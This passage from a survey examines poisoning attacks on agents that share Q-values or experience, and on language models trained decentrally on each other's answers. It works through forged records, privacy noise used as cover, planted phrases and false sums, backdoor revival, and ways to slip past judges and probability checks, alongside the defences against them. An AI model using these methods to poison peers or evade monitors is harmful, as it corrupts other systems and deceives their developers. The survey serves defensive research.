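Encryption is an alternative to noise. The survey describes a scheme by Sakuma and colleagues in which agents add encrypted Q-values without decrypting them. This protects the values more reliably than noise but needs much more computation. It also makes poisoning harder to stop, because a receiver that can't see the individual values can't trim the extreme ones.

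### Noise as cover for an attacker

Security depends heavily on who adds the noise. When the advisee randomises its choice of adviser, a malicious adviser can't avoid the randomness. But with local differential privacy, each sender adds its own noise, so a malicious sender can replace it with something worse.

Hossain and La (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argue that this noise helps attackers avoid detection. Suppose an advisee compares each Q-value it receives with earlier values for the same state and flags it if the difference exceeds a threshold. Once honest advisers add noise, many of their messages exceed the threshold, so the advisee has to raise the threshold. An attacker can then shift its values further without being flagged.

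Hossain and La's settings illustrate the size of this effect. Rewards range from −1.5 to 10, and their algorithm multiplies that range by the learning rate of 0.1 and divides by ε = 1, which gives noise with a scale of 1.15. With a threshold of 1, noise alone would set off an alarm for about 42% of honest messages. To reduce false alarms to 1%, the advisee would need a threshold of about 5.3, more than half the reward for reaching the goal.

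The problem may be even worse, because the paper's text gives the sensitivity as the full range of 11.5, without the factor of 0.1. Noise on that scale would require a threshold far larger than the range, so the check would catch nothing.

The argument is strongest for an advisee that judges each message separately. If the advisee instead kept a record of each adviser's messages, honest noise with a scale of 1.15 would typically average within about 0.2 of zero over 100 messages, so a steady shift of 1 would stand out. But the advisee would need many messages from the same adviser about values that have stopped changing, which it rarely has early in training, when advice matters most.

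In Hossain and La's attack, the malicious adviser draws its noise from a distribution with a shifted mean. It increases the shift step by step until its value for the advisee's preferred action falls below the advisee's own value, or until the shift reaches a set limit. It also keeps every message within the range of possible rewards, so simply checking whether a Q-value is possible doesn't detect the attack. The attacker needs to know the advisee's Q-values to choose the shift, but the paper's description of what the attacker knows doesn't mention them. It could estimate them by asking the advisee for advice, but those answers would contain noise too.

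Hossain and La tested the attack in a similar grid task, with a weight of 0.90 on the advisee's own values and ten repetitions of each experiment. Here an episode ended when the first agent reached the goal. On the 10-by-10 grid with ten agents, they measured:

| Malicious agents | Average steps to goal | Episodes until best reward | Episodes until Q-values settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.52 | 2,500 | 2,360 |
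| 20% | 11.33 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| 40% | 12.36 | 4,000 | 3,280 |

Two attackers out of ten made the agents take 51% more steps, even after 5,000 episodes. Four attackers raised this to 64%, so the second pair added much less damage than the first.

These results show that the attack does harm despite the heavy weight on the advisee's own values. They don't show that privacy noise made it more harmful, because all the learning experiments used noise with ε = 1. Testing this would require running the attack again without honest noise and with a correspondingly tight threshold. Hossain and La tested detection separately, on 100 random numbers, and found that a well-chosen attack raised the error without increasing the number of outliers. The claim that noise helps hide the attack therefore depends mainly on the threshold argument, which is convincing for simple detectors.

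The idea of disguising poisoning with privacy noise came from federated learning, where many devices train one model and send their changes to a server. Hossain and several co-authors had already used it there in 2021 and 2022. Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025) continue that work in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, arguing that Gaussian noise, a common alternative to Laplace noise, can enable such attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, challenge the suggestion from earlier research that differential privacy by itself makes federated learning more robust against backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a particular input triggers.

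## Exchanged experience: records the receiver did not witness

Q-values are estimates that an agent computes from its experience. Agents can also share the experience itself, as experience tuples, so that each receiver computes its own estimates. The receiver then no longer depends on the sender's estimates, but it still depends on the recorded steps having taken place. Language models that train on each other's answers depend on their peers in a similar way.

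### Other agents' steps in the replay buffer

An agent that trains a neural network usually stores its past steps in a memory called a replay buffer and learns from random batches of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains that consecutive steps look much alike, and training on them in order can be inefficient and unstable. Each entry is an experience tuple plus a flag that marks whether the episode ended there. For a batch of M entries, the agent adjusts its parameters θ to reduce

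L(θ) = (1/M) Σ [ Q(s, a; θ) − y ]², with y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ̄)

Here θ̄ is an older copy of the parameters, which keeps the learning target from moving too fast. If the flag marks the end of an episode, y is just the reward r.

Because Q-learning is off-policy, the same formula works on other agents' steps. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) tested a version in which every agent draws the same number of steps from every agent's buffer. This raised the average score significantly in a food-gathering game. In a simulated warehouse, the average hardly changed, but results varied less between runs. With four agents, one dishonest agent would supply a quarter of everyone's training data.

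### SEAC and its importance weight

The main method of Christianos and colleagues, SEAC, is for actor-critic learning, in which an agent trains two networks. The actor gives the probability π(a|s) of each action, and the critic estimates V(s), the value of a state. After each step the agent computes the advantage

A = r + γ V(s′) − V(s)

It makes the action more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. This method assumes that the agent's current policy chose the action, which isn't true of another agent's steps. SEAC corrects for the difference with an importance weight w. Agent i minimises

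L = − A log π_i(a|s) − λ Σ w_k A_k log π_i(a_k|s_k), with w_k = π_i(a_k|s_k) / π_k(a_k|s_k)

The first term uses agent i's own step, and the sum runs over the other agents k. A_k combines agent k's reward and next state with agent i's critic. The critic learns from the same steps with the same weights. λ was 1 in the experiments.

Suppose the sender chose an action with probability 0.6 and the receiver would have chosen it with probability 0.3. The sender takes this action twice as often as the receiver would, so each record of it gets a weight of 0.5.

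Sharing helped most where rewards were rare. The table shows average final scores over five runs:

| Task | Learning alone | One network trained on everyone's experience | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators chasing a prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Food gathering, 15 × 15 grid | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 20, four robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |
| Warehouse, 10 × 11, four robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |

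SEAC added less than 3% to the running time. Christianos and colleagues think the method works partly because the agents improve at similar rates. When warehouse robots learn separately, one that learns early can make all the deliveries, leaving the others few chances to earn a reward.

### Sharing only the surprising steps

Later work suggests that agents should share only a few steps. Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019), in *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already found that two agents gained nothing from exchanging randomly chosen steps. Their best method for selecting steps cut the episodes needed to complete the task by 51%.

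Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2023), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, select steps by how much they surprise the sender. The measure is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the sender's Q-value and its learning target:

error = | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

An agent sends a step to all the others if the step's error is among the largest of the agent's last 1,500 steps, for example in the top 10%. The receivers put the step straight into their replay buffers.

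In Pursuit, a game in which several agents must surround a target, this raised the total reward after 800,000 training steps from 181.4 to 454.5. Sharing between 1% and 10% of steps worked best. Agents that shared everything ended up slightly worse than agents that shared nothing, and sharing a small random selection of steps brought no significant gain. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suspect that indiscriminate sharing also explains why Christianos and colleagues saw little benefit with Q-learning.

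### What the receiver takes on trust

Nobody appears to have published an attack that forges records in SEAC or in selective sharing. The update rules show where such an attack could start, but how well it would work is untested. The closest published attack, in *Model and Method*, tampers with how agents in a cooperative group pick their actions and disguises this as ordinary exploration. The replay buffers then fill with unhelpful experience, but every record in them is genuine.

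A sender that invents records controls the reward, the next state and the end-of-episode flag, so it can do harm without reporting an unusual reward. Suppose an action earns no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 10. A forged record can give the true reward of 0 and mark the episode as finished, which lowers the learning target from 10γ to 0. A false next state can have the same effect if the receiver values that state at 0.

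A receiver that has taken the same action in the same state can check a shared record against its own result, at least if the environment isn't random. But shared experience is most useful for states the receiver hasn't visited, where it has no result of its own to check against.

In SEAC the receiver also relies on the sender's action probability, which is the denominator of the importance weight. The published method computes this probability from the sender's policy network. If agents run on separate machines and report the probability themselves, a sender can claim 0.01 instead of 0.6, and the receiver can infer almost nothing about the true value from a single action. The weight in the earlier example then rises from 0.5 to 30, so one record counts as much as 60 accurately reported ones.

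The receiver can prevent this by capping the weight. Most weights between honest agents stayed between 0.5 and 1.5 in the SEAC experiments, so a cap of 2 would rarely affect an honest record. The attacker would still have considerable influence, because in a group of four with weights near 1, only a quarter of each agent's update comes from its own experience.

In selective sharing, the sender decides which steps matter, which can mislead the receiver even if every record is true. Suppose an action gives a reward of 80 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 8. A sender that already estimates 8 has an error of 72 when it wins and 8 when it loses. If it shares only steps whose error exceeds a threshold between those two values, it sends only the wins. A receiver with one win and nine losses of its own, plus one win from the sender, computes an average of 160 / 11, or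 about 14.5.

An honest sender would cause this error by following the rule, and a dishonest one could cause it deliberately by reporting only the outcomes that suit it. Checking individual records wouldn't help, because the receiver would need to know how often the sender had tried the action, and it would have to trust the sender for that number too.

### How many forged records reverse a choice

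Suppose an agent chooses once between action a, which truly yields 10, and action b, which yields 8. If 20% of its stored records of a are forged and report a reward x, it will estimate the value of a as

0.8 × 10 + 0.2x = 8 + 0.2x

The attacker has to make x negative to push this below 8. If the receiver rejects rewards outside the range from 0 to 10, the attacker can achieve at most a tie. In general, if the true values are A and B and the lowest accepted reward is L, the forged share must exceed (A − B) / (A − L).

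This limit assumes that the attacker forges only records of a. If the attacker also forges 20% of the records of b to report a reward of 10, the estimate for b rises to 8.4, while the estimate for a can fall to 8. The attacker can therefore reverse the choice by forging more than one sixth (about 17%) of the records of each.

Prioritised replay weakens the protection further. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used this method, which draws records with large errors from the buffer more often. Suppose the agent draws them exactly in proportion to their error, and a fifth of the records of a report 0. Its estimate Q settles where the two groups of records pull equally hard:

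0.8 (10 − Q)² = 0.2 Q²

This gives Q = 6.7, well below 8, so the attack succeeds within the permitted range. Prioritised replay often includes a correction that shrinks the updates from records it draws more often. At full strength, the correction restores the ordinary average.

The 20% refers to the records of one action in one state, which may be a tiny part of the buffer. If a buffer of 10,000 steps contains 40 honest records of that action in that state, ten forged ones are enough. The forged share can also grow, because once the agent prefers b, few new honest records of a arrive while the attacker keeps sending forged ones.

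When rewards recur, a limit on the learning target is much looser than the limit on a single reward, as with Q-value advice. With rewards of up to 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target can reach 100. A forged record with a permitted reward and a false next state can therefore move the target much further than the reward limit suggests.

### What the theory of poisoned rewards adds

Most of the theory concerns an outsider who changes rewards. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker shift every reward by at most Δ. They proved that the Q-values eventually stay within Δ / (1 − γ) of the correct ones. If the best action in every state leads by at least g, the agent still learns the best policy as long as

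Δ < (1 − γ) g / 2

For a single choice between rewards of 10 and 8, where no later rewards count, this makes any shift below 1 harmless. With the same gap and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 0.01.

A similar argument works for forged records if the agent samples its buffer evenly. If a share f of the records for each action is forged, and each forged reward is off by at most D, the average reward shifts by at most fD. The choice is safe if fD stays below the same limit. With D = 10, it is guaranteed to be safe when f is below 10%. The exact threshold is higher, at 17%, because the cap on rewards stops the attacker from raising a forged reward for b by more than 2.

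Zhang and colleagues also showed that knowledge of the learner can make an attack much faster. In a chain of five states, the learner deviated from the attacker's chosen policy for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps when the attack ignored its Q-table, and for about 30 when the attack adapted to it. The adaptive attack could also shift rewards by up to 1, compared with only 0.2 for the other, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the extra knowledge. Their proofs also support the conclusion, though. An insider that only exchanges experience wouldn't see the Q-table, but one that also receives Q-value advice would see parts of it.

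Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied several agents that learn only from a fixed set of records. The attacker rewrites the rewards so that each agent's target action is its best choice whatever the others do. Any agent that avoids clearly inferior actions will then follow the attacker's policy, regardless of its learning algorithm. If the records cover every state and every combination of actions often enough, the attacker can always achieve this, and can find the smallest change to the rewards that works using linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

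The attack can require many changes in large groups, because the attacker may have to alter the rewards for every combination of the other agents' actions. With ten agents and two actions each, there are 512 such combinations for each agent. Wu and colleagues knew of no defence for this setting.

Only some of this applies to a peer that forges its own records. Limits on rewards restrict both attackers, and both can target a chosen policy. But the outsider sees the whole dataset and can rewrite every record in it, whereas honest records dilute what a peer sends. For example, when rewards range from −b to b and the target action truly earns −b while the alternative earns b, the peer must supply more than half the records of both actions to make the target action look better. The guarantee that an attack is always possible therefore doesn't apply to a peer with a small share of the records.

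The outsider can only rewrite existing records, but a peer can make up records for states that no one else has visited, where no other records dilute them. A peer can also change more than the reward. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that attacks on actions alone or rewards alone have limits that a combined attack can overcome. The attacker in that paper, like the outsider, sits between the agents and their environment, but the result suggests that control over several parts of a record is useful to an attacker.

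### Keeping each sender's records separate

A shared replay buffer mixes everyone's records. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep each agent's records in a separate batch, which makes a dishonest sender much easier to contain. A central server estimates the value of each action in each state from the agents' averages and record counts, using a method called Weighted-Clique:

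1. The server limits the largest counts, so that no agent gains influence by claiming a million records.
2. It draws a confidence interval around each agent's average, which is narrower for agents with more records.
3. It finds the largest group of agents whose intervals all overlap.
4. It averages that group's values, weighted by the limited counts.

Suppose five agents each have 100 records of action a, one agent is dishonest, and the rewards vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1. At a 95% confidence level, the formula used by Chen and colleagues gives intervals of about ±0.33. If the honest averages are all 10 and the dishonest agent reports an average of 0, its interval overlaps none of the others and the server drops it. The estimate stays at 10, whereas a shared buffer would give 8.

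To stay in the group, the attacker has to report at least 9.35, which lowers the estimate by only 0.13. With 10,000 records per agent, the attacker can shift the estimate by at most 0.013. A trimmed mean or Krum also benefits when honest averages become more precise, but Weighted-Clique can handle agents with very different numbers of records.

When agents gather experience during training, the guarantee requires at least 3f + 1 agents for f attackers, so four are enough for one attacker. The honest agents' average loss per episode, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero as training continues. These agents need to contact the server only when one of their counts has doubled. A second version, for fixed datasets, works if fewer than a third of the agents are dishonest and the honest data cover the relevant states well.

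The main drawback is that one agent's discovery no longer helps the others straight away. The server needs records of an action from at least 2f + 1 agents before it can estimate that action's value. With ten agents and two possible attackers, five must have tried the action. Until then, the version for fixed datasets values the action at zero. SEAC helped most in tasks where rewards were so rare that the main benefit of sharing was learning from another agent's success.

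Large honest batches also lose much of their value because the server limits their counts. Chen and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this loss, since the server can't verify that the best-informed agents are honest. Their algorithms need a table of states and an upper limit on the number of attackers. In the online version, all honest agents follow the same policy in separate copies of the environment. SEAC's agents use neural networks and act together in one environment, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

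### Certificates for poisoned datasets

Other defences don't need to know who sent which record. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker changed the rewards as little as possible to impose its policy. The defender works out which original rewards fit this assumption and picks the policy with the best worst-case result. That policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. However, this caution can lead to a much lower score than the best policy would get. In a four-state example, the defended agent scored 0.03, while the best policy scored 0.34. The assumption also fits an outside attacker better than a peer, which can invent records freely and has little reason to keep the changes small.

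*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains the learner alongside attackers that corrupt a fraction of its recorded rewards. This training can prepare the learner for similar attacks, but it doesn't guarantee protection against different ones.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, provide such a guarantee with differential privacy. They add noise during training to limit how much any record can affect the policy. If training on clean data gives an expected total reward J, then training on poisoned data gives at least

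e^(−ε) (J − Bδ)

where B is the highest possible total reward and δ is a small allowance for failure. The value of ε rises with the number of poisoned records. At ε = 0.69 and with a negligible δ, the agent keeps at least half its reward.

A second guarantee covers single actions. Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different noise and let them vote. If the leading action is far enough ahead, a limited number of changed records can't alter the result. The table shows the price in two Atari games for agents trained with a deep Q-network:

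| Game | Noise level | Average score on clean data | Changed episodes tolerated, average per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 20.1 | no guarantee |
| Freeway | 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | 0 | 385.4 | no guarantee |
| Breakout | 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout | 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

In Freeway, the first level of noise lowers the score by about 16%, and more noise adds much more protection with little further loss. Breakout is harder to protect because even at the highest noise level, where the agent loses 30% of its score, an average decision tolerates changes to only about 17 of the 3,648 recorded episodes.

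Liu and colleagues report that a Freeway agent keeps at least half its total reward with up to 7.17% of episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA, an earlier certified defence. The comparison is hard to interpret because 0.008% of the 976 Freeway episodes is less than a tenth of one episode, and because COPA's guarantee covered only 400 steps of a game that normally lasts 2,000. The 7.17% figure, which corresponds to 70 episodes, is more informative on its own.

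If all agents contribute equally, a group needs at least 14 members for one dishonest agent's share to stay below 7.17%. In a group of four or five, this certificate would not cover even one attacker. It also applies only to a dataset that is complete before training starts. When agents exchange records while they learn, forged records can change what the honest agents do next, and therefore the records they produce.

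## Language models that train on each other's answers

An agent that sends an experience tuple can forge the reward in it. Language models that exchange answers can avoid this because each receiver can score the answers itself. But the receiver still learns from text that another model wrote, and the score usually depends on only a small part of that text.

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible next tokens. For maths and coding questions, a program can compute the reward, typically 1 if the final result is right and 0 if wrong.

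Generating and checking answers often takes up most of the computing time in this kind of training, so developers spread the work over many machines. In decentralised training, several computers generate answers to questions, send them to one another as plain text, score the answers they receive and update their own models. Text is far smaller than a model's weights, so the computers can exchange it over an ordinary internet connection.

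### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each question there is a group of answers, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. SEAC needs a critic network to judge whether a step went better than expected. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group instead.

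Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, the main study of attacks on this kind of training, make one update per batch of answers. In that case a GRPO update amounts to increasing

(1/G) Σ A_i × (1/L_i) Σ log π(token)

where G is the number of answers in the group, L_i is the length of answer i in tokens, and the second sum runs over those tokens. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The model can't tell from it which tokens made the answer right.

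### Who trains this way

*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first such methods, Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO), published by Gensyn, a company that builds software for decentralised machine learning. Each participant trains its own model on a mixture of its own answers and other participants' answers. In a test with eight small models, taking half the training data from others raised the total reward by 94%, from 562 to 1,093. Taking three quarters from others raised it only to 946, and performance fluctuated more.

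Sharing may not explain the whole gain, because models that shared could discard answers with an advantage of zero and pick others from the pool, while models training alone had to use every answer they wrote. In a public trial with thousands of participants, where nobody filtered the answers, one type of model benefited from sharing after about 175 rounds, and a stronger type did about as well without it.

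Amico and colleagues also report that they dropped a separate reward for correct formatting, because the right format spread through the group almost immediately. Learning the format was useful because it helped answers earn the main reward, but its spread also shows how fast a writing habit can pass between models.

Prime Intellect, another company, used a more centralised design to train a model with 32 billion parameters. As Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-2*, anyone could contribute a computer to write answers, but only the company's own cluster trained on them, so there were many advisers and one advisee.

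Systems from 2026 follow the same plan. *AuroraRL* (2026) combines one trainer with answer-writing machines spread over decentralised pools of processors. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes grail, a platform where contributors known as miners write the answers and a central trainer learns from them. Two 7-billion-parameter models each gained about 50 percentage points, one on a maths test and the other on a coding test.

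### One score for every token

Suppose a group contains twelve answers to one question, three from an attacker and nine from honest models. The attacker's answers are all correct, but each opens with the same irrelevant phrase. Three of the honest models' answers are also correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so all six correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the six wrong ones get −1.

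The phrase appears only in answers that score +1, so the update makes it more likely. Opening an answer without the phrase becomes less likely, because three honest answers push it up and six push it down. The arithmetic is correct, and within this group the phrase does correlate with being right.

The effect depends on how good the honest models already are:

| Honest answers correct, out of 9 | Advantage of a correct answer |
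|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0 |

A poisoned answer therefore does the most damage early in training or on hard questions, and none if every answer in the group is correct. Developers tend to avoid such groups because the model learns nothing from them. Jaghouar and colleagues kept requesting answers until they had a full batch with non-zero advantages. This makes training more efficient but removes the groups where poison would be harmless.

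### Four attacks

Blagoev and colleagues tested attacks under two ways of sharing answers. In horizontal sharing, all participants answer the same questions, and each writes some of the answers to every question. In vertical sharing, each participant picks its own questions and writes all the answers to them. With four participants, 32 questions and twelve answers per question, an attacker writes 96 of the 384 answers either way. The attacker writes three answers to every question in horizontal sharing, and all twelve answers to eight questions in vertical sharing.

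In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 100 iterations, and each experiment ran with five random seeds. The attacker tried to plant one of four behaviors: opening with an irrelevant phrase, stating that 2 + 2 = 5, loading an unnecessary library, or writing correct but far too long answers. Loading an extra library is dangerous if its owner can add harmful code to it later.

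| Planted habit | Sharing | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | Horizontal | In almost 100% of answers after about 40 iterations |
| False sum | Vertical | About 90% success |
| Unneeded library | Horizontal | Just over 50% success |
| Overlong answers | Vertical | Length more than doubled |

The phrase probably spread so fast because it stayed the same while the rest of the text changed with the question. The honest models received it 96 times per iteration, or 3,840 times in 40 iterations.

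The 90% success rate for the false sum understates the harm, because some of the remaining answers were also wrong, such as 2 + 2 = 3, but counted as failed attacks. The poisoned models also did markedly worse on separate test questions that called for adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The library attack scored lower partly because models often solved a problem without using any of the library's functions.

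The honest models' rewards during training fell noticeably under the library attack and slightly under the phrase attack. To detect these drops, an operator would need a clean run for comparison, and wouldn't normally have one.

### How many answers the attacker needs

For horizontal sharing, a short calculation shows how the attacker's share matters. Suppose all the honest answers are wrong and a share f of the group is poisoned and correct. The mean reward is f, so each poisoned answer has an advantage of √[(1 − f) / f]. Multiplying by their share of the group gives their combined push:

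f × √[(1 − f) / f] = √[f (1 − f)]

The effect is largest when half the group is poisoned, and poisoning a fifth of the group already achieves 80% of that maximum. Blagoev and colleagues reached the same conclusion from experiments in which horizontal attacks failed once the attacker's share became very low.

In vertical sharing, a low share of malicious participants protected the honest models much less, and the false-sum attack worked almost as well with fewer of them. An attacker who writes a whole group of answers decides which answers the poisoned ones compete with. The attacker can also choose questions that suit the attack, which the false-sum attack requires because most questions don't involve adding 2 and 2.

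The phrase and length attacks worked about as well when the reference answers were withheld from participants, because an attacker can write several solutions to a question and assume that the most common result is correct.

Models with 3 billion parameters were vulnerable too. Most attacks took longer to succeed, which is consistent with the advantage table, since these models get more answers right. The library attack did about as well as before, and the length attack did better. No larger models were tested, so the experiments don't show how fast a much larger model would learn the same behaviors. A larger model would still give a poisoned correct answer a positive advantage whenever some of the other answers were wrong.

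### Checking the text of an answer

GRPO has an optional penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. The penalty barely slowed the phrase attack and hampered ordinary learning, so Blagoev and colleagues proposed two other defences.

The first defense works when all participants hold the same model. Honest participants in these experiments always picked each token from the model's 50 most likely next tokens. A receiver can therefore run an incoming answer through its own copy and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50 at its position. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the library but not the false sum, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =", even if the model would rarely produce it.

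If participants train different models, an unlikely token does not prove an attack, because it may be likely under another participant's model. The second defence therefore uses a separate language model to judge each answer, and sets the reward to 0 if the judge finds malicious or irrelevant content.

A rejected answer then trains the model against the attack. In the group of twelve, if the judge rejects the three poisoned answers and accepts the honest ones, each correct honest answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each poisoned answer gets −0.58, so the model learns to avoid the phrase. This may be why the false-sum attack succeeded until about iteration 50 and then faded as the models unlearned it. The judge stopped the phrase and library attacks completely.

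Its quality depended heavily on the judge and on the instructions. Blagoev and colleagues measured how many answers different judges accepted:

| Judge | False sum accepted | Phrase accepted | Honest solution accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, explains its criticism first | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, explains its criticism first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
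| 32 billion parameters, explains its criticism first | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

A more capable judge is not necessarily a better defence. The judge used in the defence (first row) rejected a quarter of the good solutions. The largest judge accepted nearly all of them, but it also accepted more than a third of the answers with the irrelevant phrase and often didn't mention the phrase in its criticism.

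Blagoev and colleagues argue that a judge with 14 billion parameters is sufficient for trained models of any size. That seems optimistic, because they tested it on fairly easy maths problems with answers limited to about a thousand tokens, while Jaghouar and colleagues trained their model to reason for up to 10,000 tokens on much harder problems. Blagoev and colleagues also note that some tasks may have no adequate judge. A model can't act as its own judge while it trains, either. When they tried this, the models learned to accept everything, because accepting high-reward answers raised their rewards and nothing rewarded them for spotting an attack.

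None of the attackers adapted to the defences. An attacker could, for instance, add text designed to manipulate the judge, but Blagoev and colleagues leave this case to future work.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives another reason to test attacks in combination. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in the examples that a language model imitates in its first stage of fine-tuning, and clean training afterwards almost completely suppressed it. Poisoning 5% of the data behind the reward in the later stage also had little effect on its own, but the two attacks together made the backdoor reappear. The paper studies corrupted datasets for centrally trained models, and it leaves out GRPO because the centralized version resists poisoned preference data. Even so, poisoned answers might similarly revive a backdoor planted in the starting model, which a test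 of the answers alone would miss.

### Why long answers get through

Neither defence stopped the attack that makes answers longer. The attacker asked the shared model the same question 80 times and sent the longest correct answer. The probability check found nothing unusual because the model itself had generated every token, and the judge found little to flag because the reasoning was sound. The attacker manipulated only the choice of answer, and a single answer doesn't show how many others were discarded.

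Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to each task. Jaghouar and colleagues used a softer version in INTELLECT-2 so that users could control how long the model reasons. Each question came with a target length, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below it, so a correct answer 2,000 tokens over the target earned 0.4 instead of 1.

In the example of twelve answers, suppose the attacker's three correct answers are each 2,000 tokens too long and the honest answers are on target. The penalty then lowers the advantage of the attacker's answers from +1 to about +0.12 and raises that of the correct honest answers to +1.59. The penalty took time to work in the INTELLECT-2 runs, where the model's answer lengths approached their targets slowly and training ended before the model could follow them precisely.

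### Checking where an answer came from

A receiver can also ask for evidence that the right model produced an answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that INTELLECT-2 uses. While the model writes, the sender records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer once every 32 tokens and compresses each set into 258 bytes. A verifier with the same model runs the finished text through it and compares the values. Checking is up to 100 times faster than writing because the verifier can process the whole text at once.

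Different hardware produces slightly different numbers, so the comparison has to allow some error. In the tests, at most 28 of the 128 values differed in order of magnitude in honest reruns, compared with at least 67 when the instructions had been secretly changed and at least 125 when a different model had been used. With a limit of 38 such differences, TOPLOC classified every case correctly. Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a model's weights to be much harder to detect.

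TOPLOC shows only that the model processed the text, so someone could produce an answer by other means, run it through the correct model afterwards and send a genuine record. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore added more checks. Validators examine the probabilities of the tokens, because text from a smaller model contains too many tokens to which the large model assigns a low probability. They also reject an answer that ends at an improbable point. A formula assigns the questions, so contributors can't choose convenient ones, and the system penalises and expels anyone whose answers fail.

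These checks mainly target contributors who want to save computing time. A poisoner may change only a few tokens in an answer of several thousand, which would hardly affect the overall pattern of probabilities. Blagoev and colleagues' rule, which tests every token separately, would be more likely to catch such changes. The validators already run each answer they check through the model, so adding the rule should require little extra computation.

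INTELLECT-2 may also be vulnerable to false rewards. Contributors' machines ran the code tests, and the listed checks require only that a reported reward lies within the permitted range, so a contributor could report a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. Rescoring the answers on the trusted cluster would prevent this.

A stricter defence would require answers to be exactly reproducible. If everyone uses the same model, the same public random seed and arithmetic that gives identical results on every machine, each question has only one permissible answer per seed. A sender then couldn't insert a phrase or pick the longest of 80 attempts. Blagoev and colleagues think this could be a perfect defence but didn't build it. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a similar commercial system, in which others can rerun the model and challenge its output within a set period.

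Cryptographic proofs can avoid a full rerun, but they used to be impractical. Ong and colleagues estimate that one earlier method would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the sender commit to a record of the whole computation and then reveal a few randomly chosen parts of it. This cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. Without a fixed seed, a sender could still choose among several genuine answers.

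### When every participant has a different model

All these checks depend on knowing which model should have written the answer. In SAPO, each participant's model changes in its own way, so a verifier would need an up-to-date copy of every one. Even with those copies, the checks would not catch an attacker that trained its own model to use the unwanted phrase, because the answers would really come from that model.

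Participants in SAPO send the question and the reference answer along with their own answers. A receiver that scores answers against the reference it was sent could reward a wrong answer, so local scoring protects it fully only if it can work out or look up the correct result independently.

Even honest answers can do harm when the models differ. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two 4-billion-parameter models on each other's maths answers. One of them averaged 63.5% on seven tests before training. Training without the other model's answers raised this to 68.4% or 71.7%, depending on the algorithm, but pooling the answers without weighting them lowered it to 58.3%. Their method, HACPO, reached 75.5% by giving less weight to answers from weaker models and to answers to which the receiving model assigns low probability.

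That second weight offers little protection against a short phrase, because it averages over all the tokens in the answer. Suppose the phrase has five tokens, and the sender's model gives each a probability of 1 while the receiver's gives each a probability of one in a million. In a 700-token answer, the phrase lowers the weight by only about 9%. HACPO then applies a further discount to unlikely answers.

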